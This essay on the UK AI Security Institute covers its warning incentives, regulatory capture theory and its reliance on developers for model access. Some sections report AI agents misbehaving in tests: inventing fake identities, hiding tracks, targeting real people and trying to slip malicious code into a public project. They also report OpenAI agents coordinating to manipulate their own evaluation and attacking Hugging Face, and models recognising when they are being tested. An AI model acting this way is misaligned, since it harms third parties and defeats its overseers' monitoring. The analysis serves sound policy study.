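AISI's warnings don't block a model the way an FDA rejection blocks a drug, but this doesn't lower the threshold at which AISI should warn. Suppose developers hold a model back after only one warning in ten. False alarms then cause a tenth as many needless delays, and correct warnings prevent a tenth as many disasters. Society's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.1 for a false alarm and from 3 to 0.3 for a missed danger, so the threshold is still 0.25.

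The threshold falls if a developer can respond with something less harmful than a delay. If a fix would remove the danger at a loss of 0.2, society wants a warning whenever the probability of danger is above 0.2/3.2, or about 0.06. This favours telling developers privately about even doubtful flaws, as AISI did with the weaknesses it found in ChatGPT's safeguards.

Each false public warning makes people less likely to believe the next. If we add 0.1 to the harm of a false alarm for that lost trust, and still assume that developers act on one warning in ten, the harm is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a missed danger, and the threshold rises to 0.40. A body with no legal powers depends on people believing it, so it has good reason to be slower than a regulator to warn the public.

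AISI's incentives also differ from the FDA's. The FDA approves each drug and is responsible for that decision, whereas AISI approves nothing and can share the blame for a disaster with the developer and ministers. AISI's false alarms are easier to see. Nobody learns what a rejected drug would have done on the market, but a company can release a model despite AISI's warning, and the public will then see whether anything goes wrong. Developers can also retaliate by withholding their next model. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. The company's explanation was that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, which does not suggest retaliation.

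These incentives push AISI towards silence about particular models. A general warning about the future of AI is safer for AISI, because it gives no single developer a reason to take offence and years may pass before anyone can show it was wrong. If AISI followed its own interests, we would expect it to warn about AI in general more readily than about named products.

### AISI's inquiry into its own test

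AISI did name a product in the summer of 2026, when it also had to report on its own testing. During one of AISI's cyber tests, the Mythos model invented fake identities, hid its tracks and targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task 19 times across 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Staff shut the tests down within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

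AISI wrote that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, though it could have blamed only the models. It had given the agents open internet access without any monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. Mistakes in some task instructions also made legitimate success seem impossible to the agents.

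AISI deserves credit for disclosing those mistakes, because outsiders would have struggled to find them. But it could hardly have hidden the attack itself, because the agent had left traces on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and a member of the public had opened the suspicious program. If AISI had said nothing and someone else had told the story, its reputation would have suffered much more.

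In October AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often went ahead with an attack even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

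AISI's inquiry into its own accident is not independent, but Anthropic also analysed the events. AISI would look better if the model was at fault, while Anthropic would look better if the test was. Anthropic stressed that AISI had run the test without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, but its own figures were still damaging. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the test, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate such a result, so it is good evidence that AISI did not invent a danger to excuse its own mistakes.

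They still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic could take credit for better training, while AISI would have more work to do if the models recognised tests. AISI planned to ask METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside review, which could help settle the matter.

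The accident may have helped AISI. An agency that loses control of a test would normally expect to lose standing, but this test also showed politicians why they might need testers. The Straits Times reported that security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put pressure on governments to act. The Treasury announced AISI's new funding on 24 October, the day after the second inquiry came out, but it had almost certainly settled the sum earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the accident led to the funding. Still, an evaluator has less to fear from its own accidents if the public takes them as evidence that AI is dangerous.

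### The letter of 29 November 2026

A month after the Budget, de Zoete and Burnikell sent the prime minister a much broader warning. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

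Much of their evidence came from the developers. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, reports that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents through almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic's models led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

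Other figures concerned oversight. Anthropic's automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of its agents' work, of which people had read about 50. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being evaluated in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the evaluation. When checking another model's conduct, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. AISI published more evidence of this kind three days later in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

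A follower of Niskanen would say that danger brings evaluators money, and would point to the October Budget. In Washington, Congressman Obernolte cited an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when he argued for more CAISI funding, according to FedScoop. The letter also brought AISI new work. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

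The timing fits this explanation badly, however. The Treasury had already promised the £120m, so AISI could not have written the letter to win it, though a warning might help with the next budget. It was also Burnham who asked AISI to publish the letter, which he could use in his upcoming campaign for a G20 agreement on AI.

The other explanation is that the evidence warranted a warning. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation, and some 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. AISI also gave reasons for doubt, which a bureau that wanted to frighten ministers would have had reason to leave out. According to Inc. Russia (2026), its directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and that many of their figures were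 developers' own estimates.

People with no stake in AISI's budget had reached a similar view. Fist, Khan and colleagues concluded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence pointed to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was less clear on how this would affect the speed of progress and severe risks. They still wanted governments to prepare. Both views are consistent with a low warning threshold. If a missed danger would harm society nine times as much as a false alarm, a public-spirited adviser should warn once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A reader who thinks the danger unlikely may therefore disagree with AISI about the evidence, or only about how harmful each kind of error would be.

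AISI has also published good news, which counts against a constant bias towards reporting danger. In December 2025 it reported that the time its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by the models tested. These results are weaker evidence against a fear of offending developers, because developers would have welcomed them.

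Better records could distinguish between the explanations. AISI could record its probability of danger each time it issued a warning, and researchers could later check the warnings it had been least sure about. If about a quarter of those proved right, its threshold for warning would be near 0.25, and if only a tenth did, near 0.10. The success rate of all its warnings would be less useful because it would depend on how many obvious dangers AISI had encountered. The check would fail wherever a developer had fixed the flaw, since even a real danger would then cause no harm.

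Measurable forecasts can be checked against later results. By February 2026, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Tests of later models will show whether that pace holds, and if it slows, AISI's response will be informative about its incentives.

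The most direct evidence would come from results that AISI has not published. An auditor with access to them could check whether AISI published worrying findings more often in the months before budget decisions. If AISI had mostly held back reassuring results, that would support the view that it exaggerates danger. If it had mostly held back bad news about particular companies' models, that would suggest it was protecting its relations with developers.

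## Regulatory capture: the theory and how to recognise it

AISI might hold back bad news about a company's model because the evidence was weak or because the developer needed time to fix a dangerous flaw, but many people would conclude that the industry had captured it. Since the 1970s, economists have explained why companies can gain influence over the bodies that oversee them. However, scholars who re-examined some of the best-known examples found much less evidence of capture than critics had assumed.

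### Why a small industry can outbid the public

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can tax, forbid and compel, and a company that can turn those powers against its rivals will offer campaign money, services to a political party, and votes in exchange.

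Suppose a rule would earn five companies £100m in total and cost 50 million people £3 each. The public would lose £150m, which is more than the companies would gain. But each company stands to make £20m and can afford a team of lobbyists, while a voter who spent an afternoon studying the rule would lose more than £3 worth of time. Elections don't solve the problem, because people vote on many issues at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and few voters notice the money this saves them.

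Stigler expected powerful industries to ask for protection from new competitors more often than for cash. His example was American limits on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5bn a year. He thought half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but oil refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where trucks threatened the railways less, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the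 variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

The railways therefore did not get everything they wanted. Farmers also had influence, and concern about road damage apparently played a part. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built this kind of compromise into the theory in 1976. In his model, politicians need support from both companies and consumers, so they give neither side all it wants.

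For example, suppose people buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of £p, and each unit costs £20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to £20, while a monopoly would charge £60 and make £1,600. Cutting the monopoly price to £55 would cost the industry only £25 in profit but would be worth £212.50 to consumers, so even a politician close to the industry has reason to make the cut. Raising the competitive price from £20 to £25 would earn the industry £375 and cost consumers £387.50, so a politician who gives industry profit slightly more weight than consumers' losses will allow the rise. If the politician values a pound of profit one and a half times as much as a pound of benefit to consumers, the politician's best price is £40, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

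In Peltzman's theory, capture is usually partial and varies with how much the public cares. The British government proposed compulsory testing in October 2026, soon after several alarming AI incidents. This fits the theory, but the government could also have acted because it had learned something new about the danger.

AISI has few of the powers that Stigler argued industries seek from the state. It cannot set prices, grant subsidies or keep new companies off the market. Developers have more to gain from influencing the politicians who decide whether any body should have such powers. But AISI does have information, some of which a developer may not want disclosed.

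### The price of an inspector's silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) worked out when a company could pay an inspector to hide evidence. In their model, a legislature hires a monopoly without knowing whether its costs are high or low. If its costs are low, the company can pretend they are high and keep the difference. An inspector sometimes finds proof of the true costs. Nobody can forge this proof, but the inspector can hide it by claiming to have found nothing.

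An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw in a model is in a similar position. Let D be the amount the developer would lose if the evaluator disclosed the flaw. The developer would spend up to D to prevent that. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so let each pound the developer spends be worth only k pounds to the inspector. The best offer the developer can make is then worth kD. If the inspector receives a reward R for disclosing the flaw, honesty pays when

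R ≥ kD.

(In the original model, k is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost of getting a pound's worth of benefit to the inspector.)

Cash bribes are rare and illegal, which keeps k low. The 1988 working paper by Laffont and Tirole lists subtler favours: a future job, a friendship, help for politicians with influence over the agency, or not criticising the agency in public. An inspector with a strong sense of public duty gets less satisfaction from any of these favours, which lowers k further.

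But even a low k can leave a large temptation if D is high enough. Suppose disclosure would delay a model and cost its developer £100m, and k is 0.01, so that 99% of whatever the developer spends is wasted. The inspector would still need a reward of £1m for disclosing the flaw, which is ten years' pay for an official earning £100,000 a year.

The official's incentive to disclose depends on the difference between the rewards for disclosure and silence. Doubling the official's salary would not help if it were paid regardless of what the report said, but a good salary does help if the official could lose it for staying silent. If getting caught would end a career worth £2m, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to offset the developer's offer, even with no reward for honesty.

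Working in teams also helps. If four testers had the proof and any of them could disclose it, the developer would have to split its £100m among them, and a reward of £250,000 each would be enough. This protection disappears if a single director decides what the evaluator publishes, because the developer then has to persuade only that person.

The legislature in the model can also reduce D by changing the company's contract so that less money depends on the inspector's report, though this creates some inefficiency. Governments could do something similar by asking developers to fix most flaws privately and saving public warnings for the worst. Developers would then have less reason to influence the evaluator, but also less reason to avoid flaws.

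Campaign groups, like companies, might want evidence hidden. In a version of the model where production causes pollution, the legislature orders less production when it is unsure about costs, so environmentalists can gain if the inspector hides proof that costs are high. Similarly, a group campaigning to delay an AI model might want a reassuring test result kept private, so an evaluator needs a reason to disclose good news as well as bad.

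Nobody pays a bribe in the model's solution, because the legislature always makes honesty worthwhile. A lack of bribery scandals is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator faces no temptation, since the safeguards may be working or bribes may have gone undetected.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people are too quick to blame capture when regulation fails. Their definition, which Wallach quotes in a review of the book, requires an accuser to say what the public interest is, show that policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

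One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for regulatory capture is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, and predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' point of view as it got older. The letter shows what one well-connected lawyer expected, but it is not evidence of what the commission later did.

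The history of American radio is a better test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers assumed that the existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, describes a study by Moss and Jonathan Decker that found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. The stations had little need to apply any, because listeners and manufacturers wanted the same decision. More frequencies would have made radios more expensive and worsened reception of existing broadcasts.

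The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is harder to classify as a case of capture. The oil industry did put pressure on the agency, but Christopher Carrigan found that voters and members of Congress had also pushed it to favour the industry and given it aims that were hard to combine. Elected politicians can make an agency friendly to business without any company capturing it.

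Signs of capture are especially easy to misread in technical fields. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that a regulator may have to make concessions to companies because it needs their information, and that the result can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. AISI's dependence on developers for access is a reason to look for capture, but it would produce some of the same friendly behaviour towards them in an evaluator that cared only about the public.

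Those who allege capture have interests too. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents to examine who makes the allegation. She argues that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they didn't get what they wanted from it.

Even proven capture does not always make an agency worse than useless. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the public still gains from the regulation overall, and strong if it loses. Let B be the benefit of the regulation without capture, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. In the simplest version, capture is weak while

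B − K − C > 0

and strong once the total falls below zero. An evaluator that provides £150m of benefit for £70m could lose up to £80m to capture and still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. A government that finds weak capture should normally repair the agency, whereas strong capture can justify closing it or starting again.

If a ministry trusted a falsely reassuring report and dropped its own precautions, the public would be less safe than if nobody had tested the model. Small biases in an evaluator's reports could therefore amount to strong capture, where the public would be better off without the evaluator, if people relied heavily enough on those reports.

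### Research on capture in AI policy

Most research on regulatory capture in AI has looked at companies' influence over laws and public debate, which is easier to observe than influence over test results. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. It also lists 15 ways an industry can influence policy.

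The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. The abstract by Wei and colleagues gives the most commonly mentioned forms of influence:

| Form of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
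| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures count how many experts raised each subject, not how much any of it changed policy. The sample was only 17 people, and none of the groups interviewed represented the industry. The interviews are still a useful guide to where to look for capture. The most common answer matters for evaluators because a company that persuades everyone to worry about one risk may never have to hide a bad result about another. Officials may also come to share the industry's assumptions without any pressure.

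In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They counted 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing law, including copyright and privacy law. The articles often linked these to the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

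Birhane and colleagues call the problem an emergency but state that their study does not measure how much capture takes place. Many of their instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has not captured the courts, which may still rule against it. News coverage also over-represents conflict, since reporters seldom cover a routine meeting in which officials ignored a lobbyist.

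*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This result is less alarming than one common theory of capture would suggest, which holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

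Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can control the information regulators receive through public comments alone. Companies might still do so through private meetings, where they have less competition, or through information that only developers hold. That information matters far more to an evaluator than the number of articles in a written comment.

### Opposite fears about AI rules

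People who worry about capture disagree about what developers would do with their influence. Some, including most of Wei's experts, expect companies to weaken safety rules. Others expect the largest companies to support strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the second fear its well-known name, "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which made the bans respectable. Bootleggers made money because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to meet, or even like each other.

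The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI. It accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere, but argues that their warnings give large developers a respectable reason to ask for rules that raise their rivals' costs. A £5m compliance cost would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of £10bn, but 10% for one with revenue of £50m.

Older industries offer some support. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later pointed out that even rules that improve safety can favour large firms. Established drug companies can more easily bear the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small American banks left the market after the financial reforms of 2010. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect the companies already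 selling it.

A rule can hurt small companies without large ones having arranged it. R Street explains why incumbents might want such rules but doesn't show that they obtained one. According to its own figures, quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the lead has passed between five or six companies. R Street treats this competition as a motive for seeking protection, but it also suggests that no company had yet secured much protection.

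Moss and Carpenter think the first fear describes modern regulation better. They believe corrosive capture, their term for companies' attempts to weaken or avoid rules, has become more common than the use of rules to keep out competitors. Stigler wrote when American agencies controlled prices and entry in whole industries, such as airlines and trucking. Most health and safety rules give companies fewer opportunities to block competitors.

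The same developer might support a testing requirement that it already meets and oppose a stricter one that would delay its next model. The details of its lobbying would reveal more about its motives than its general support for regulation. For example, if a large developer opposed exempting small companies whose models were too weak to be dangerous, concern for safety would be a poor explanation.

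R Street would prefer that private bodies, such as insurers and standards organisations, compete to provide oversight. Companies would then have no single public agency to capture, but they could shop around for a lenient private overseer.

AISI creates less of a barrier than a licensing agency would, because nobody needs its approval to sell a model. It could still favour large companies if hospitals and ministries began to insist on models that the government had tested. AISI has time to test only a limited number of models, so a new company waiting for its turn would lose customers to companies whose models were tested first.

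### Capture of a body that only tests

Since AISI has no rules to weaken, capture would have to show up in its tests and reports. The evaluator could soften a finding, choose tests the model was likely to pass, or publish too late for the result to matter. A developer could also use an accurate result as an endorsement. Each of these can also happen without capture.

| What happens | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could help |
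|---|---|---|
| A "serious" flaw becomes a "possible" one after the developer reads the draft | The developer corrected a mistake | Earlier drafts and the developer's comments |
| The evaluator gives its testers too little time to find a flaw | It has too few staff | Who set the limit, and the limits for other companies |
| A critical report comes out after the model's release | The developer needed time to fix the flaw | Whether good news about the same model came out sooner |
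| A company advertises that the government tested its model, but leaves out the results | The evaluator had agreed to keep the results private for security reasons | Whether the evaluator objected, and who asked for secrecy |

An evaluator can soften its findings without writing anything false, by describing more of the doubtful cases as uncertain. This has the same effect as raising the threshold for a warning.

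Capture can be harder to spot when it affects the choice of test. AISI's red team broke through ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours. If it had stopped after four, it could have truthfully reported that it had found no way through. To interpret that result, a reader would need to know how long the testers had worked and how long they usually worked.

Delay matters most when a company is about to release a model. A warning that arrives a month later may still help the public, but by then the company has made its sales and its customers have built products on the model. Immediate publication also carries a risk, since a report on an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Agreeing on a publication deadline before anyone knows the result would make it harder for a developer to ask for more time only when the result is bad.

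Developers can use an evaluator's tests as an endorsement without any misconduct by the evaluator. This would not yet be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because no public policy has changed. It would come closer to capture if developers used AISI's voluntary tests to persuade Parliament that a law was unnecessary, and if the evidence showed that the public needed one.

The first part of the standard is also harder to apply to AISI. Critics of an agency created by law can compare its conduct with the purposes set out in its statute. AISI has no statute, so critics would have to rely on the government's published description of its job, which ministers can rewrite, as they did in 2025. Such a change can look like capture to someone who preferred the old remit, even if no company asked for it.

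### The allegation against the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. In their study of news articles, Birhane and colleagues make an accusation about the code that is specific enough to test. They allege that the code, drafted with the industry's participation, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

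The AI Act's stated aims supply a definition of the public interest. They include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so making human rights protections optional looks like a move away from that aim. But the Act also aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI. A defender of the change could argue that simpler rules served this second aim, and a critic would need to show that the loss of protection was greater than the gain.

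If the code did weaken with every draft, that would also meet the requirement for a repeated shift and would be harder to explain as a single mistake or a last-minute compromise.

The evidence is weakest on whether the industry caused the shift. Companies took part in the drafting, but participation is normal and often useful, and it does not show that the drafters changed the text because companies wanted them to. Birhane and colleagues mention another possible cause, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for deregulation. If she would have wanted a lighter code even without lobbying, the change was a political choice. If companies had persuaded her, it could still be capture, but showing that would require evidence from their dealings with her as well as from the drafting.

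The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. If true, it probably describes weak capture, because the AI Office kept its legal powers and began using them in August 2026. Investigators could look for evidence by comparing each draft with what companies, rights groups and governments had asked for. If rights groups had also accepted optional protections, the episode would start to resemble the radio decision of 1927. The case for capture would be much stronger if the drafters had copied a company's wording over everyone else's objections, and internal messages showed that they did so to keep the company from withdrawing.

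## Dependence on developers for models, information and computing

AISI has more reason than the EU's AI Office to worry that a company will stop cooperating. The company could still sell its models in Britain, but AISI would lose the access it needs for its best-known work.

### What a test requires

Evaluators want access to a model before release because the developer can still fix it then, and because nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded and copied it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both of the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

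A full test requires more than the public version of a model. Developers add filters that block dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in the July tests that went wrong, AISI had Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without these filters so that it could measure their abilities. Testers also need the version with filters, since that is what customers will use.

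Time and computing determine how many attempts the testers can make. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of AISI's 122 runs that July, or about 8%. If every run had carried the same risk, an evaluator that could manage only 10 runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 30 runs, the chance would have been 8%. (The real risk varied by model, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents.)

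The best closed models usually run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so an evaluator needs the developer to provide computing capacity as well as permission. A low limit on requests can weaken a test as much as a short deadline. The developer may also be able to see the evaluator's prompts. An evaluator could keep its methods private by running the model on its own machines, but the developer has a reason to refuse, because the evaluator would then hold a copy of the model, one of the developer's most valuable secrets.

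Testers can interpret results better if they know how a model was trained. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a virology test correctly. If the same questions were in its training data, the score overstates its ability. If the developer trained it to withhold dangerous knowledge, the score may be too low. AISI's researchers reportedly get no information about how the top models are trained, so they have to guess which of these applies.

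Evaluators do not depend on developers in this way when they test open-weight models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can remove these models' safeguards and test them for as long as it can pay for the computing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them. But AISI's most valuable work is on closed American models.

### What the voluntary agreements promise

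Developers agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to submit new models to the institute, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. By 2024 the committee was concerned by suggestions that some had not done so. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish the developer's reasons, with bad publicity as the only penalty.

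Official descriptions of the current agreements remain broad, and include no guarantee of a minimum testing time, an amount of computing or details of training. Ministers say that AISI gets models before deployment, and one, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that close collaboration "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". Developers have sometimes given AISI models without safeguards, as in the July tests, but that doesn't mean they are required to.

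The same descriptions don't specify whether developers see drafts of AISI's reports or can block publication. AISI has published results that embarrassed developers, including its report on Mythos 5, so if they have a veto, they don't always use it.

A developer that sees a draft report can correct mistakes and point out details that would help an attacker. If it can also veto publication, readers can no longer assume that the published reports are representative. Suppose AISI tests ten models, gets damaging results for four, and developers block three of those four reports. Readers would see seven reports, one of them damaging, and estimate that 14% of models have serious problems, when the true figure is 40%.

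A list of every model tested would undo much of this harm without requiring AISI to reveal any secret results, because readers could treat the three missing reports with suspicion. But when the government announced new tests in October 2026, it did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI gets access to models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It also found too few controls on how companies use models internally before release. If the main danger is AI that helps to build its own successors, some of the riskiest use could happen before AISI receives anything to test.

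### The price of a damaging report

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has to consider what a critical report might cost it. Let access be worth v in each period, such as the time between one model and the next. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which measures how much the evaluator values the next period compared with this one. If access ended now, the evaluator would lose

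δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ).

Suppose that publishing a damaging finding ends access for good with probability p. Publishing then pays only if its gain G satisfies

G > pδv / (1 − δ).

With v = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, future access is worth 9, and a one-in-five chance of losing it is an expected loss of 1.8. The evaluator will therefore publish only if it values publishing at more than 1.8, almost twice the value of one period of access. The threshold is the same for an evaluator that expects a damaging finding in every period and has to choose between always and never publishing. If it always published, it would have a 33% chance of keeping access after five reports.

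The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Situation | Gain needed to justify publishing |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 1.8 |
| The developer is more likely to retaliate (p = 0.5) | 4.5 |
| The evaluator cares less about the future (δ = 0.5) | 0.2 |
| The developer withholds only its next model | 0.18 |
| Five developers provide equal shares of the value, and only the one criticised retaliates | 0.36 |
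| Someone else has a 20% chance of ending access in each period anyway | 0.51 |

An evaluator that thinks about the long term is easier to intimidate here because it has more to lose, although we normally want officials to think that way. The table also suggests that AISI is safest when it works with several developers that don't retaliate together. A single company with a much better model than its rivals would have more power over AISI.

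An evaluator that keeps quiet to preserve access may be serving the public. Access lets it find other dangers, and the public may lose more from an untested model next year than from an unpublished report this year. Its silence becomes a problem when it values access more than the public does, perhaps because working with secret models brings prestige. If access is worth only 0.5 to the public in each period, the public wants to see any finding whose publication is worth more than 0.9. An evaluator with a threshold of 1.8 would withhold findings whose publication is worth between 0.9 and 1.8.

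An evaluator that tells the developer about a flaw privately has even less reason to publish it. Once the company has fixed the flaw, publishing it does less good, so G falls, while the risk to the evaluator's access may stay the same. The public is safer from that flaw but doesn't learn how often the company's models have such flaws.

### Why developers might not retaliate

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but the developer chooses whether to withdraw, and it also loses something by withdrawing. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak told The Star. A company that is the only judge of its models' safety will have trouble convincing customers and politicians that they are safe. An outside test can help if people believe the tester.

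Suppose a developer gains 3 units of benefit from being tested in each period. It would lose 8 units from a damaging report, and it expects one a quarter of the time. Its expected loss is 2, less than its gain, so it stays. If it expected damaging reports half the time, its expected loss would be 4 and it would leave. AISI can therefore criticise companies to a limited extent without losing them.

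AISI can't protect itself by never criticising anyone, though, because its tests are useful to developers partly because it is willing to embarrass them. If it published only good news, its approval would soon be worth much less than 3, and developers would have little reason to submit models.

Developers also get free expert help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before deployment. A company that withdrew from this testing would have to find such flaws itself or risk an attacker finding them first.

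OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this account. AISI's report on the July tests named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, yet AISI tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September. The report reflected much worse on Anthropic, which withheld its next Mythos model. There is no evidence that the report caused this decision, though the sequence looks like retaliation. Events later that month suggested another explanation.

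### How AISI lost and regained access in autumn 2026

After the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technologies. Their chair said that partners could cut off access at a "whim" (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*).

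On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for a small group of approved partners. AISI was not among them, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only the US government would review frontier AI.

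In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, repeated Anthropic's explanation that only American organisations had the model, and wrote that AISI was in "daily conversation" with its industry partners, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that AISI's "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example.

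No one has shown the letter to be inaccurate, but it was also what an evaluator anxious to keep its access would write. It contained no criticism of Anthropic, no request that Parliament create a legal right to test, and no explanation of why the model was available only to Americans. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not given AISI a reason for the restriction.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the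 report to Bloomberg the next day.

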